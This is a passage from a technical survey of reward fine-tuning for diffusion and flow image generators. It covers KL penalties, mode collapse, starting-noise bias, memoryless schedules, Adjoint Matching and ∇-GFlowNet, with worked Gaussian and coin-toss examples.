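which is N(1, 1/2), with a standard deviation of 0.707. The reward has pulled the mean halfway to its peak at 2 and narrowed the distribution somewhat.

The sampler is x = μ + σz, with z a standard Gaussian draw and two trainable numbers that start at μ = 0 and σ = 1. Its expected reward is

E[r] = −((μ − 2)² + σ²)/2

Any spread lowers the score, even when the mean is in the best place. Gradient ascent gives

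dμ/dτ = 2 − μ and dσ/dτ = −σ

with the solution μ = 2 − 2e^(−τ) and σ = e^(−τ). The mean approaches 2 while the spread shrinks to nothing. No gradient explodes along the way. Both derivatives only get smaller, and the collapse is as smooth as training can be.

With the penalty included, the objective also loses KL(p ‖ p_base) = (μ² + σ² − 1)/2 − log σ, and the equations become

dμ/dτ = 2 − 2μ and dσ/dτ = 1/σ − 2σ

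The 1/σ term comes from the entropy and grows without limit as the spread shrinks, so the sampler cannot collapse. Training stops at μ = 1 and σ² = 1/2, which are exactly the target's mean and variance. Because this sampler has a single step, the KL term compares finished samples directly. In a long sampling chain, the penalty is usually a sum over steps, so the starting noise can shift the result.

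| Training time τ | μ, reward only | σ, reward only | μ, with KL | σ, with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Stopping the reward-only run early never gives the target distribution. The run follows the line σ = 1 − μ/2, so when its mean reaches the target's mean of 1, its standard deviation is 0.5, below the target's 0.707.

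In this example, the run misses the target by a fairly small amount. Its KL divergence from the target is lowest at μ = 0.85 and σ = 0.57, where it is 0.06, compared with 1.15 for the base model. Anyone who could stop the run there would get most of the benefit of the full objective.

Early stopping works less well when there is more than one direction. If we add a second coordinate y, again N(0, 1) under the base model, with an extra reward of −10y²/2, the target's standard deviation in y is 1/√11, or 0.30. Reward-only training shrinks the standard deviation in y as e^(−10τ), so at the best stopping time for x, about τ = 0.55, it is 0.004, nearly 80 times too small. No single stopping time suits both coordinates. An image has thousands of directions, and a neural reward model surely curves more sharply in some than in others. Early stopping should therefore preserve variety where the reward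 is nearly flat and lose it first where the reward curves most sharply, regardless of how much variety the target has in each direction.

The same example shows what each term contributes:

| Terms in the movement | Optimum in general | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| ∇r | Point mass at the reward's maximum | All samples at 2 |
| ∇r and λ∇log p_base | Point mass at the target's highest peak | All samples at 1 |
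| ∇r and −λ∇log p | Density proportional to exp(r/λ) | N(2, 1) |
| All three | Target distribution | N(1, 1/2) |

### Local peaks and shared weights

The reward in the example has one peak, so the path ends at the lemma's optimum. With several peaks, it may end elsewhere. Suppose the reward has peaks of height 1 at x = −2 and 1.5 at x = 2, with the lowest point between them at 0. If every sample starts from N(0, 1) and moves uphill independently, half end at each peak and the average reward is 1.25. The lemma's optimum puts every sample at the higher peak, for an average of 1.5, but training stops before reaching it because no small move can improve a sample at the lower peak.

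The share of samples at each peak depends only on how much of the base distribution was on that side. Raising the second peak to a height of 15 would leave the shares equal, while the target distribution at λ = 1 would shift almost entirely to that side. A policy-gradient method compares rewards across samples, and can move probability from one peak to the other without passing through the valley between them.

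The repulsive term lets samples cross a valley, but this can be very slow. The crossing time grows roughly in proportion to the ratio of the target's density at the peak to its density at the bottom of the valley. The complete flow therefore has the right stationary distribution, but can take far longer to reach it than any training run lasts.

Real networks don't move samples independently, because the same weights produce all of them. When the weights follow the average reward gradient, the sample made from noise z moves by

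dx(z)/dτ = E_z′[K(z, z′) ∇r(x(z′))]

where K(z, z′) is the product of ∂G_θ(z)/∂θ with the transpose of ∂G_θ(z′)/∂θ. It measures how far a weight update that helps one sample also moves another. In the Gaussian example K = 1 + zz′, and the average comes out as exactly 2 − x, so that sampler does move each sample as if it were free. But a sampler that could adjust only μ would carry all its samples in the same direction, including any that were already on a good peak of their own.

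In an image generator, K links different prompts as well as different noise. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned on HPSv2 with only the 45 animal prompts, and the learned style carried over to prompts about other subjects. This is useful when the style is an improvement, but an update for cats that adds a particular kind of light to the background may also add it to images of dogs and houses.

This could explain why outputs for different prompts grow alike even when the reward depends on the prompt, although the lemma predicts a separate best image for each prompt. The mechanism is plausible but has not been demonstrated, and confirming it would require measuring K during a collapse. Shared weights could also move a model closer to the lemma's global optimum, if the combined gradients from many samples move the rest across a region of lower reward that they would not have crossed alone.

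### Mode-seeking in a model too small for its target

"Mode-seeking" has an older meaning that is easy to confuse with the collapse under reward alone. It describes what happens when a limited model minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(p ‖ p*), where p is the model's distribution and p* is the target. The forward divergence is KL(p* ‖ p). Fine-tuning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence, as the derivation of p* showed, so the term can wrongly suggest that the penalty causes the collapse it should prevent.

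Whether it does depends on what the model can represent. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on distilling video generators into faster ones, has an exact result for a target P made of several components P_i that do not overlap, with weights π_i. A student model that can copy only one of them has

KL(P_i ‖ P) = −log π_i

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the student reaches its minimum divergence of 0.51 by copying the heavier component, compared with 0.92 for the lighter one. The contents of the missing component don't affect the student's loss. But a student that can represent the whole mixture reaches zero divergence only by keeping both components in the right proportions.

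*Variational Refinement for Importance Sampling Using the Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2021) states that minimising reverse KL gives too narrow a distribution unless the model family contains the target. Even when the family doesn't contain the target, the fit doesn't always concentrate on one peak. In *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024), a single Gaussian fitted to a two-peaked target settled between the peaks when they were close together and on one of them when they were far enough apart. When the peaks are well separated, *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) finds that reverse KL has a local minimum near each, so the starting point can determine which peak the fit ends up on.

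More capacity therefore reduces the mode-seeking that comes from reverse KL, but it allows reward-only training to get closer to a point mass. In the worked example, the sampler could represent the target, and minimising reverse KL recovered it exactly.

At very low temperatures the distinction matters less, because the target is nearly a point mass. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that p* tends to a point mass as λ goes to zero, assuming that a single sample has the highest reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the usual intuitions about forward and reverse KL do not carry over well to this kind of training. They argue that the shape of the target matters more, and that this shape depends on λ and on how reward differences compare with differences in base probability.

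GX-Chen and colleagues add that when a rare solution and a common one have equal reward, tuning λ cannot change their relative probability, which stays the same as in the base model. Their experiments use language models and chemical language models, but the argument about the target applies to any generator.

A weak KL penalty can also reduce variety when the model has limited capacity. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that mark each output as valid or invalid. The ideal result is the base model with its invalid outputs filtered out, which keeps all the variety among valid ones. Suppose the model cannot represent that filtered distribution exactly. As the KL weight shrinks, the penalty for invalid outputs grows relative to the KL penalty, until a model that repeats a few reliably valid outputs scores better than a varied one that sometimes makes mistakes.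 This is a qualitative prediction. An image generator fine-tuned with LoRA could in principle lose variety in the same way, in addition to any collapse caused by its objective.

### Is the reward at fault, or the objective?

Clark and colleagues concluded from the collapse in their own runs that "reward hacking points to deficiencies in existing rewards". They thought better fine-tuning methods could help by exposing those deficiencies sooner. Jena and colleagues quote this passage and reject it. They argue that maximising expected reward inevitably causes collapse, whatever the reward.

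Both teams use "reward hacking" for two different failures. One is lost diversity, where the model makes nearly the same image again and again. The other is artefacts, where the image scores well but a person would not want it. If r(x, c) measured exactly how much people like image x for prompt c, maximising it would still lose diversity, because it would give one image per prompt or an arbitrary mixture of images tied for the highest reward. It would not produce artefacts, because people would like each of those images as much as any possible image.

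Jena and colleagues are right that samples can lose diversity even when the reward has no flaw. In the Gaussian example, the reward is exact and the samples still converge on 2. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for policy-gradient training. Clark's dropout test also fits this explanation, but it isn't decisive, because a bias shared by all parts of the reward model would survive dropout.

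The lemma does not show that deficient rewards are irrelevant, because it does not address whether the highest-reward image is any good. Clark and colleagues rewarded images for being hard to compress and got an octopus with too many arms. The objective explains why training pushed the reward so high, but only the reward explains the arms. The training code ran the JPEG algorithm itself, so the reward was not a faulty estimate. It was flawed because it left out everything else people want in a picture. An artefact therefore needs a gap between the reward and what people want, and that gap can exist even when the reward is computed exactly.

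Clark's position on diversity is also defensible. Someone who asks for four images usually wants four different ones, and a reward that scores one image at a time cannot capture that preference, which one could call a deficiency of the reward. Fixing it requires a score for sets of images, or some other term that makes the objective nonlinear in p, rather than a more accurate score for single images. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call the added term part of the reward. Clark and colleagues tried a bonus for dissimilar images within a batch, which raised diversity but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images overly stylised.

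The shape of the reward also affects how much diversity a real run loses. If a reward rose to some standard of quality and stayed flat above it, its gradient would be zero for every image that met the standard, and those images would stay as varied as they were. This is consistent with the lemma, because all of those images tie for the maximum. Learned reward models are not designed to have such a plateau, and small differences in their scores among equally good images are enough to pull samples together. These differences are a kind of fault in the reward, though they would produce no visible artefact.

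*TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two failures, lost diversity and the amplification of unreliable rewards, but attributes both to reward maximisation. The mathematics above supports this explanation for lost diversity but only partly for artefacts, because the target distribution also favours whatever the reward overrates.

Suppose one in a million base-model images has an odd texture that scores one point higher than ordinary images, and all ordinary images score the same. At λ = 0.1, the target multiplies the odds of the texture by e^10, or about 22,000, so it appears in about 2% of images. At λ = 0.05, the factor is e^20, or about 485 million, and the texture appears in more than 99% of images. Reward-only training would move towards the texture however strongly the reward is weighted. The base term keeps such artefacts rare when λ is large enough, but when λ is small,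 even a perfect sampler of p* would produce them often, and only a better reward would fix that.

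## What a KL penalty achieves, and why the starting noise matters

The KL between finished samples is harder to compute for a long sampling chain than for the one-step sampler in the worked example, because it requires adding up the probability of a finished image over every path that could have produced it. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) describes the probability of a finished image as intractable for diffusion models. Most methods therefore penalise changes to the path at each step. This penalty is much easier to compute, but the optimum under it is generally not the target distribution, because fine-tuning changes the path from each starting noise but not how often that noise occurs.

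*Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a very weak penalty on finished samples differs from no penalty. As λ shrinks towards zero, the target concentrates on the highest-reward sample that the base model can produce. With λ set to zero, the search covers every possible x, including regions far from the reward model's training data, where its scores are unreliable. The distinction is less sharp in real samplers because they add Gaussian noise, which gives every image some tiny probability. The penalty is therefore very large for strange images but doesn't rule them out.

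### Steering the sampler at a cost

Stochastic optimal control is the mathematics of steering a random process as cheaply as possible. Write the noisy base sampler as dx = b(x, t) dt + σ_t dB, where the drift b = v + (σ_t²/2)s is the part of the motion that is not random. Fine-tuning adds a control u to the drift:

dx = [b(x, t) + σ_t u(x, t)] dt + σ_t dB

Over a short step of length h, the base sampler and the controlled sampler both make a Gaussian move with variance σ_t²h, but their means differ by hσ_t u. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, which here is h|u|²/2. Adding up the steps gives

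KL(p(path | x_0) ‖ p_base(path | x_0)) = E[½ ∫ |u(x_t, t)|² dt]

Girsanov's theorem makes this exact in continuous time. *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (Han, Razaviyayn and Xu, 2024) derives the version for DDPM's discrete steps, where each step adds to the KL penalty a known constant times the squared difference between the two networks' scores.

The control problem is to maximise E[r(x_1)] minus λ times this path KL. Its solution depends on the value function, which is the lowest expected cost from state x at time t onwards, counting reward as negative cost and measuring everything in units of λ:

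V(x, t) = −log E_base[exp(r(x_1)/λ) | x_t = x]

The average is over the paths the base sampler could take from x without control. V is low where the base sampler has a good chance of reaching a high reward, and the best control, u* = −σ_t ∇V, pushes the state towards those regions. This sign convention follows Domingo-Enrich and colleagues; Uehara and colleagues use −λV instead.

Estimating ∇V is difficult because the logarithm is outside the average. One shortcut is to swap the two and follow the gradient of the average reward, divided by λ. Tang (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control*, wrote that it was unclear how good this approximation is in general. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, solve a Gaussian case for samplers that follow the reward without any fine-tuning. In the worked example, their formulas give a mean of 1.45 and a standard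 deviation of 0.61, while the target has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71. A badly estimated value function can therefore over-optimise the reward even when the objective contains the right penalty.

### Why the optimum differs from the target

Fix one starting noise x_0. The objective then has the same form as J, with paths in place of samples, so it has the same kind of solution:

p*(path | x_0) = p_base(path | x_0) exp(r(x_1)/λ) / Z(x_0)

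The constant that makes these probabilities sum to one is Z(x_0) = E_base[exp(r(x_1)/λ) | x_0], which equals exp(−V(x_0, 0)). Multiplying by the fixed distribution of starting noise and summing out the intermediate states gives

p*(x_0, x_1) = p_base(x_0, x_1) exp(r(x_1)/λ + V(x_0, 0))

Each start has its own constant, but the target distribution requires the same constant for every start. As a result, a start that usually leads to good images produces no more samples than one that usually leads to poor images. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this the initial value function bias.

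By the chain rule for KL divergences, the path KL equals the KL between finished samples plus the average KL between the paths that lead to a given finished sample. The path KL is therefore an upper bound on the endpoint KL, and *Scalable Diffusion SBI for Compositional Inference under Simulator Misspecification* (2026) warns that the two objectives are not identical. They would have the same optimum if fine-tuning could reach the target while leaving the paths to each finished sample unchanged. This is usually impossible with a fixed starting distribution, because making some images more common would also make the starting noise that leads to them more common.

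### A coin toss as the starting noise

Suppose the starting noise is a fair coin and there are two possible images, A and B. Heads leads to A 90% of the time and tails leads to A 10% of the time, so the base model makes A half the time. Let r(A) = ln 3, r(B) = 0 and λ = 1. Then exp(r/λ) is 3 for A and 1 for B, so the target share of A is (0.5 × 3)/(0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 75%.

The path penalty treats each side of the coin separately. From heads, the weights are 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for A and 0.1 for B, so A's share rises to 2.7/2.8 = 96.4%. From tails, they are 0.3 and 0.9, so A's share rises to 25%. Heads and tails remain equally likely, so A's overall share is the average of the two, 60.7%.

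| Set-up | Share of A from heads | Share of A from tails | Overall share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Path penalty, fair coin | 96.4% | 25% | 60.7% |
| Path penalty, coin reweighted to 70% heads | 96.4% | 25% | 75% |
| Path penalty, outcome independent of the coin | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Path penalty, coin fully determines the outcome | 100% | 0% | 50% |

At the 60.7% optimum, the KL between finished samples is only 0.023, but the path KL is 0.061. The other 0.038 comes from changes in how often A and B follow heads or tails. The last row corresponds to a deterministic sampler, where any change of outcome would make the path KL infinite, so A's share stays at 50%. Likewise, the term σ_t u in the control equation vanishes when σ_t = 0.

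### How much noise removes the bias

For Gaussian distributions, Dandapanthula and Boffi give the biased optimum in closed form. It depends on the squared correlation ψ between the starting noise and the finished sample under the base model. In the worked example, with λ = 1, the formulas reduce to

mean = 2(1 − ψ)/(2 − ψ) and variance = (1 + (1 − ψ)²)/(2 − ψ)²

If the sampler uses the straight-line schedule and a constant noise level σ, then ψ = exp(−πσ²/2). The table shows how the result changes with σ:

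| Noise level σ in training | Squared correlation ψ | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Target | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |

Too little noise leaves the samples too close to the base model, with too low a mean and too much spread. This is the opposite of collapse, so if a run with a path penalty still collapses, the starting bias is not the cause. A more likely cause is a very low temperature or a poor approximation to the control.

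The bias can still lead a developer to choose a bad temperature. Someone training at σ = 0.5 might lower λ because the reward improves too little. At λ = 0.32 the mean reaches the target's value of 1, but the standard deviation falls to 0.58, below the target's 0.71. In this example, no λ gives both the right mean and the right spread at that noise level.

### Learning a new starting distribution

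One remedy is to let fine-tuning change the distribution of starting noise as well as the path. Uehara and colleagues do this in a method called ELEGANT. If ν is the new starting distribution and p_0 the usual Gaussian, the objective becomes

E[r(x_1)] − λ E[½ ∫ |u|² dt] − λ KL(ν ‖ p_0)

(The objective printed in their paper gives the last term half this weight, apparently by mistake, since their solution requires the full weight.)

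Tang shows that the problem splits in two. The best control from each starting point doesn't depend on ν, so one can solve for it first. The best achievable value from x_0 is then −λV(x_0, 0), and choosing ν means maximising the average of that value minus λ KL(ν ‖ p_0). This is the original fine-tuning problem again, with −λV as the reward and p_0 as the base distribution, so the answer is

ν*(x_0) ∝ p_0(x_0) exp(−V(x_0, 0))

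The factor exp(−V) cancels the exp(V) that caused the bias, so the finished samples follow the target exactly. For the coin, exp(−V) is 2.8 for heads and 1.2 for tails, which gives 70% heads and a 75% share of A. The distribution of paths leading to each finished sample is also the same as in the base model, so the path KL, including its starting term, equals the endpoint KL at this optimum.

ELEGANT has three stages:

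1. Run the base sampler many times and train a network to predict the value of each starting noise.
2. Train a second sampler that begins at a fixed point and produces starting noise from ν*. A single Gaussian could be too simple, since ν* may have several peaks.
3. Fine-tune the main sampler using starting noise from the second one.

The first stage is error-prone at low temperatures because exp(r/λ) varies enormously between samples. Uehara and colleagues recommend predicting the reward instead, which is accurate if the random variation around the prediction is the same for every start. In the coin example, this shortcut gives 70.7% heads at λ = 1, close to the correct 70%. At λ = 0.1, it gives 99.98% when the correct share is 90%. A's overall share is nearly 100% either way. In an image generator, though, almost never using some starts could remove good images that only those starts produce.

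Tang also bounds the total variation distance between the model's output and the target, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. Errors in the learned control and in the learned starting distribution each add a term to the bound. The control term grows as the sampler's noise shrinks, so the bound is not very informative for nearly deterministic samplers.

Learning the distribution of the starting noise suits deterministic generators well. If the starting noise fully determines the image, reweighting the noise is enough to reach the target, and the path needs no control. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) takes a related approach, learning a correction to the starting noise with a KL penalty that keeps it near the usual Gaussian. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that learning the start only moves the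 difficulty elsewhere and requires an auxiliary model, which is true for a long noisy chain.

### The memoryless noise schedule

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues keep the starting distribution fixed and make it independent of the finished sample. Their memoryless schedule is

σ_t² = 2η_t, with η_t = β_t(β_t α̇_t/α_t − β̇_t)

where a dot means the rate of change with time. For the straight-line path, this gives the 2(1 − t)/t mentioned earlier.

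With this schedule, the intermediate states leading to a finished sample x_1 have the same distribution as blends of x_1 with fresh Gaussian noise. At t = 0 the blend is pure noise, so x_0 is independent of x_1. E_base[exp(r(x_1)/λ) | x_0] is therefore the same for every x_0, which makes V(x_0, 0) constant. This removes the bias, and the optimum is the target distribution.

Some other schedules, including noisier ones, also make the start and the sample independent. But Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only σ_t² = 2η_t lets developers fine-tune with one sampler and then generate with any other. At the optimum, the control changes how often each finished sample occurs but does not change the distribution of paths that lead to it. Under the memoryless schedule, the fine-tuned states at time t are therefore blends of target samples and noise, as if someone had pretrained a new flow model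 on images drawn from p*. On the straight-line path, the drift in training is 2v(x, t) − x/t, and the v that the network learns is that new model's velocity field, so it can be used directly in the deterministic ODE. Under any other schedule, the usual conversion between velocity and score fails for the fine-tuned model.

The noisy sampler's lower image quality therefore matters only during training. DDPM sampling uses the memoryless noise level, so training with it and a path KL should leave little starting bias.

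Dandapanthula and Boffi note that an infinite noise level at t = 0 causes numerical instability, that developers use other schedules instead, and that none of these can reach the target exactly. But the remaining error can be very small. In the worked example, if a 40-step sampler follows the memoryless schedule from the end of its first step onwards, the squared correlation between start and sample is below 0.001, whatever happens in the first step, and the mean is off by less than 0.001.

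The schedule is now a common starting point for theory and algorithms. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues use it in their algorithm, Adjoint Matching. *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2026) lists memorylessness as a requirement for an unbiased estimate of the optimal control. *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models* (2026) rewrites all the algorithms it compares in terms of this schedule.

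Methods based on rejection sampling avoid the path penalty. They generate images from the base model, accept or reject them based on reward, and train on the accepted ones. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* shows that a generalised version of this procedure constrains the KL between finished samples without computing their probabilities. Exact rejection sampling becomes impractical at low temperatures because it needs too many draws. Tang gives the average number of draws per accepted sample as the largest value of exp(r/λ) divided by its average under the base model. The coin example needs only 1.5 draws. If one image in a million had a reward one point above all the others, sampling at λ = 0.05 would need about a million.

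### Squared penalties that only resemble a KL divergence

Many methods use a simpler penalty, the squared difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned network and the base network. Passaro and colleagues note that only a time-weighted version of this penalty equals the path KL. For the straight-line path with memoryless noise, the correct weights are

path KL = E ∫ [t/(1 − t)] |v_θ − v_base|² dt = E ∫ |ε_θ − ε_base|² / [t(1 − t)] dt

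where ε is the network's prediction of the noise. A change in velocity should cost 0.11 times its squared size at t = 0.1 and 9 times its squared size at t = 0.9. An unweighted velocity penalty therefore restricts the early steps, which set the layout, too much compared with the late ones. An unweighted noise-prediction penalty is less distorted. Its correct weight is 11 at both of those times and 4 halfway between them, so the plain version charges too little at the two ends.

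Passaro and colleagues also point out that velocity penalties apply to changes in the sampling process even when the distribution of finished images stays the same. Some faster training methods weaken the link to the KL further by evaluating the penalty on newly noised copies of finished samples, using time weights chosen by rule of thumb.

The difference matters most when training uses a deterministic sampler. Changing the velocity of an ODE generally makes the path KL infinite, but the squared penalty stays finite and training can proceed. The penalty then only discourages moving samples, with no entropy term to keep them apart. In the worked example, the smallest penalty for moving a finished sample by a distance d is proportional to d², whatever its starting point. Balancing this penalty against the reward gives an optimum on the line σ = 1 − μ/2, which reward-only training also follows.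 In this example, an unweighted velocity penalty with deterministic sampling therefore has the same effect as stopping reward-only training early, and loses the same amount of variety.

### Convergence, and penalties other than KL

Training may not reach the optimum even when the optimum is known. Han and colleagues prove convergence for a DDPM sampler controlled at each step. If the KL weights are large enough, each one-step problem has a single best control. Their algorithm repeatedly evaluates and improves the current control, and the error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round.

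The guarantee requires large KL weights, so it has limited relevance to actual fine-tuning. It probably doesn't cover temperatures as low as those used by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues. Han and colleagues also keep the starting noise fixed and allow general noise levels, so the algorithm can converge to the biased optimum. That optimum matches the target only if the chain is memoryless and every step has the same KL weight.

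Tang extends the theory to f-divergences, a family of measures that includes KL. For most of them, the normalising constant of the ideal distribution is hard to separate from the reward, so Tang defines a simpler substitute that the KL-based control method can reach using a modified reward. With the forward KL divergence, however, the substitute is proportional to p_base(x)/r(x), which makes high-reward samples rarer, whereas the exact solution makes them more common.

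*Generalized Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control and FBSDEs* (Wang and Wang, 2026) replaces the quadratic control cost with a general function of time, state and control. The quadratic cost gives the path KL. Other choices can make the cost vary over time or encourage the control to act in only a few directions. If the sampler is deterministic and the base drift is zero, a power of the control's size gives a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move. The base drift of a real flow model is not zero, so this cost is not a Wasserstein distance from the base model's outputs.

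These general costs usually have no closed-form optimal control. Wang and Wang instead characterise the solution with a pair of stochastic equations, one running forwards from the start and the other backwards from the reward. They also give conditions under which a unique solution exists. These conditions require a noise level that is bounded and never reaches zero, which excludes both deterministic samplers and the exact memoryless schedule.

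## Training objectives whose solution is the target distribution

Under the memoryless schedule, the target distribution is the optimum of a control problem whose solution has a known form, u* = −σ_t ∇V. If ∇V were available, fine-tuning would be ordinary regression. Training would fit the network's velocity at each sampled state to the base velocity plus a known correction.

In regression, the reward gradient sets the size of a correction, and training stops changing the network once it has made that correction, whereas direct reward backpropagation keeps moving a sample up the gradient until it reaches a peak. ∇V is hard to estimate because the reward scores only finished samples. The methods below estimate it in different ways, and several also change the control problem, so their solution is no longer exactly the target distribution.

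### Adjoint Matching

The control problem is to minimise E[½ ∫ |u|² dt − r(x_1)/λ]. Take one path from the noisy sampler, and suppose x_t moved slightly while all the later noise stayed the same. The adjoint state a_t is the gradient of the path's remaining cost with respect to that movement. At the finished sample it is −∇r(x_1)/λ, and earlier values follow from running this equation backwards:

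da/dt = −(∇b)ᵀa − (∇u)ᵀ(σ_t a + u)

Here ∇b and ∇u are the Jacobians of the base drift and the control. Averaged over all paths through the same state, a_t is the gradient of the expected remaining cost, which equals ∇V when the control is optimal. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues therefore begin with the loss

½ ∫ |u_θ(x_t, t) + σ_t a_t|² dt

and treat x_t and a_t as fixed numbers when differentiating it. Expanding the square shows that its gradient is the same as the one from backpropagating the whole penalised objective through the chain. This basic version is therefore an old method in a new form.

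The new step is to delete the second term of the adjoint equation. At the optimum, u* is the average of −σ_t a over paths through x_t, so σ_t a + u* averages to zero there. Multiplying it by ∇u*, which is fixed once x_t is fixed, still gives an average of zero. What remains is the lean adjoint:

dã/dt = −(∇b)ᵀã, with ã = −∇r(x_1)/λ at t = 1

The optimum u* remains the only solution after this deletion. Suppose some control matches the average of −σ_t ã at every state. The deleted term then averages to zero under that control too, so restoring it doesn't change the average adjoint. The control therefore also solves the basic problem, whose only solution is u*.

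Away from the optimum, the lean version gives a different gradient from backpropagation. It is cheaper, because it doesn't need the Jacobian of the control, and it can be less noisy near the end of training, when the deleted term contributes only noise. For a flow model on the straight-line path, one training iteration has four steps:

1. Sample paths with memoryless noise: x_{t+h} = x_t + h(2v_θ(x_t, t) − x_t/t) + √h σ_t ε, where ε is fresh Gaussian noise.
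2. Score each finished sample and set ã = −∇r(x_1)/λ.
3. Carry ã backwards through the base model: ã_{t−h} = ã_t + h[∇(2v_base(x_t, t) − x_t/t)]ᵀã_t.
4. Update the weights to reduce the sum over steps of |(2/σ_t)(v_θ − v_base) + σ_t ã_t|².

The squared term is zero when v_θ = v_base − ((1 − t)/t)ã_t. Each state on each path therefore gives a noisy target for the velocity, and the network learns the average of these targets.

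The reward gradient is still multiplied by every Jacobian in the chain, but these Jacobians now come from the frozen base model, so training can't make them grow. In the one-dimensional worked example (base N(0, 1), reward peaking at 2, λ = 1), carrying the gradient back to time t multiplies it by t/(t² + (1 − t)²). This factor never exceeds 1.21 and falls to zero at t = 0, the start of sampling, where a memoryless sampler's state has no influence on the final sample. An image model's Jacobians may amplify the gradient more.

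The loss also doesn't require estimating the score of the current outputs, as the repulsive term in the Wasserstein gradient flow did. Fine-tuning changes only the drift. The sampler still adds as much noise as before, which keeps the samples spread out.

The guarantee assumes that the control can be adjusted freely as a function, that time is continuous, and that the base model is perfect. Beyler and Bach caution that gradient descent on a loss need not reduce the loss or converge when part of it is treated as fixed. They also caution that a network with finitely many weights can stop at a control that isn't optimal, because its weights can't move the control in every direction. In practice, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues shift σ_t slightly to avoid dividing by zero.

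A small experiment suggests that Adjoint Matching can nevertheless get close to the target. Beyler and Bach used it to fine-tune a flow model on a version of their two-cluster example, where the tilted distribution can be calculated exactly. As they varied the temperature, the results followed the predicted relation between average reward and the share of samples in each cluster. At the highest rewards the shares were more uneven than predicted, which they think could be an artefact of optimisation.

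### ∇-GFlowNet

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are step-by-step samplers that learn to produce each object with probability proportional to a positive reward. Write P_F(x′|x) for the probability of a generation step from x to x′, and P_B(x|x′) for the probability of the noising step back. GFlowNet training also uses a flow function F, an unnormalised density over noisy states. Detailed balance requires, for every pair of neighbouring states,

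P_F(x′|x) F(x) = P_B(x|x′) F(x′)

so that as much probability flows forwards as backwards. Squaring the difference between the logarithms of the two sides gives a loss that needs only reward values. Liu and colleagues instead take logarithms and differentiate with respect to x′, which lets them use the reward's gradient:

∇_{x′} log P_F(x′|x) = ∇_{x′} log P_B(x|x′) + ∇_{x′} log F(x′)

F(x) disappears because it doesn't depend on x′. The resulting condition is called ∇-DB. On its own, it leads to a distribution that depends on the reward but not on the base model.

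The base model satisfies the same condition with its own P_F and F, and it shares the same noising process. Subtracting its condition cancels P_B and gives residual ∇-DB:

∇_{x′} log [P_F(x′|x)/P_base(x′|x)] = ∇_{x′} log F̃(x′)

where F̃ is the ratio of the two flow functions. The forward loss is the squared difference between the sides. A reverse loss comes from differentiating with respect to x instead, and a terminal loss sets ∇log F̃ to ∇r/λ at the finished sample. F̃ is proportional to exp(−V), so this is again a regression onto −∇V.

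Liu and colleagues prove that the finished samples follow the target distribution if all three losses are zero for every possible pair of states. No real run can meet this condition exactly. Both models take Gaussian steps of the same variance, so the left side depends only on the difference between their means and is the same for every x′, but the right side varies with x′ unless the reward is linear. Training can therefore match only an average over the next states, although the mismatch shrinks as the steps get smaller.

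The proof also drops a factor of 1/F̃(x_0), which is valid only if F̃ has the same value for all starting noise. Otherwise, dropping it causes the same starting bias as before. This bias should be small here because Liu and colleagues sample with 50-step DDPM, which is close to memoryless. An imperfect base model that violates detailed balance adds another bias, and they derive a correction for it that uses an extra learned term.

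Learning ∇log F̃ from nothing would be slow, because the reward enters only at the end of the chain. The forward-looking estimate gives it a head start:

∇log F̃(x_t) = γ_t ∇r(x̂(x_t))/λ + g_φ(x_t)

Here x̂(x_t) is the network's one-step guess at the finished image, γ_t is a factor that weakens the guess at noisy steps, and g_φ is a smaller U-Net that learns the remaining correction. The terminal loss pushes g_φ toward zero at the finished sample, where no correction is needed.

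Each epoch generates 64 paths, but most experiments train on only 10% of the transitions. The algorithm picks them from evenly spaced intervals and always includes the last step, so that step gets more weight than any other. An output regulariser penalises the squared change in the network's predictions since the previous update, with a strength of 2,000 or 5,000 depending on the reward. This penalty vanishes once the model stops changing, so it slows training without changing the solution. Some runs also leave out the reverse loss, even though the proof requires it.

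On LAION Aesthetic, Liu and colleagues use extremely low temperatures, with λ between 0.0001 and 0.0002. At λ = 0.0001, a score difference of 0.001 points changes the target odds by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. A run of 200 updates is very unlikely to have reached a target that sharp, so stopping early, as well as the objective, probably contributes to the variety that remains in their images.

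### SQDF and the one-step estimate

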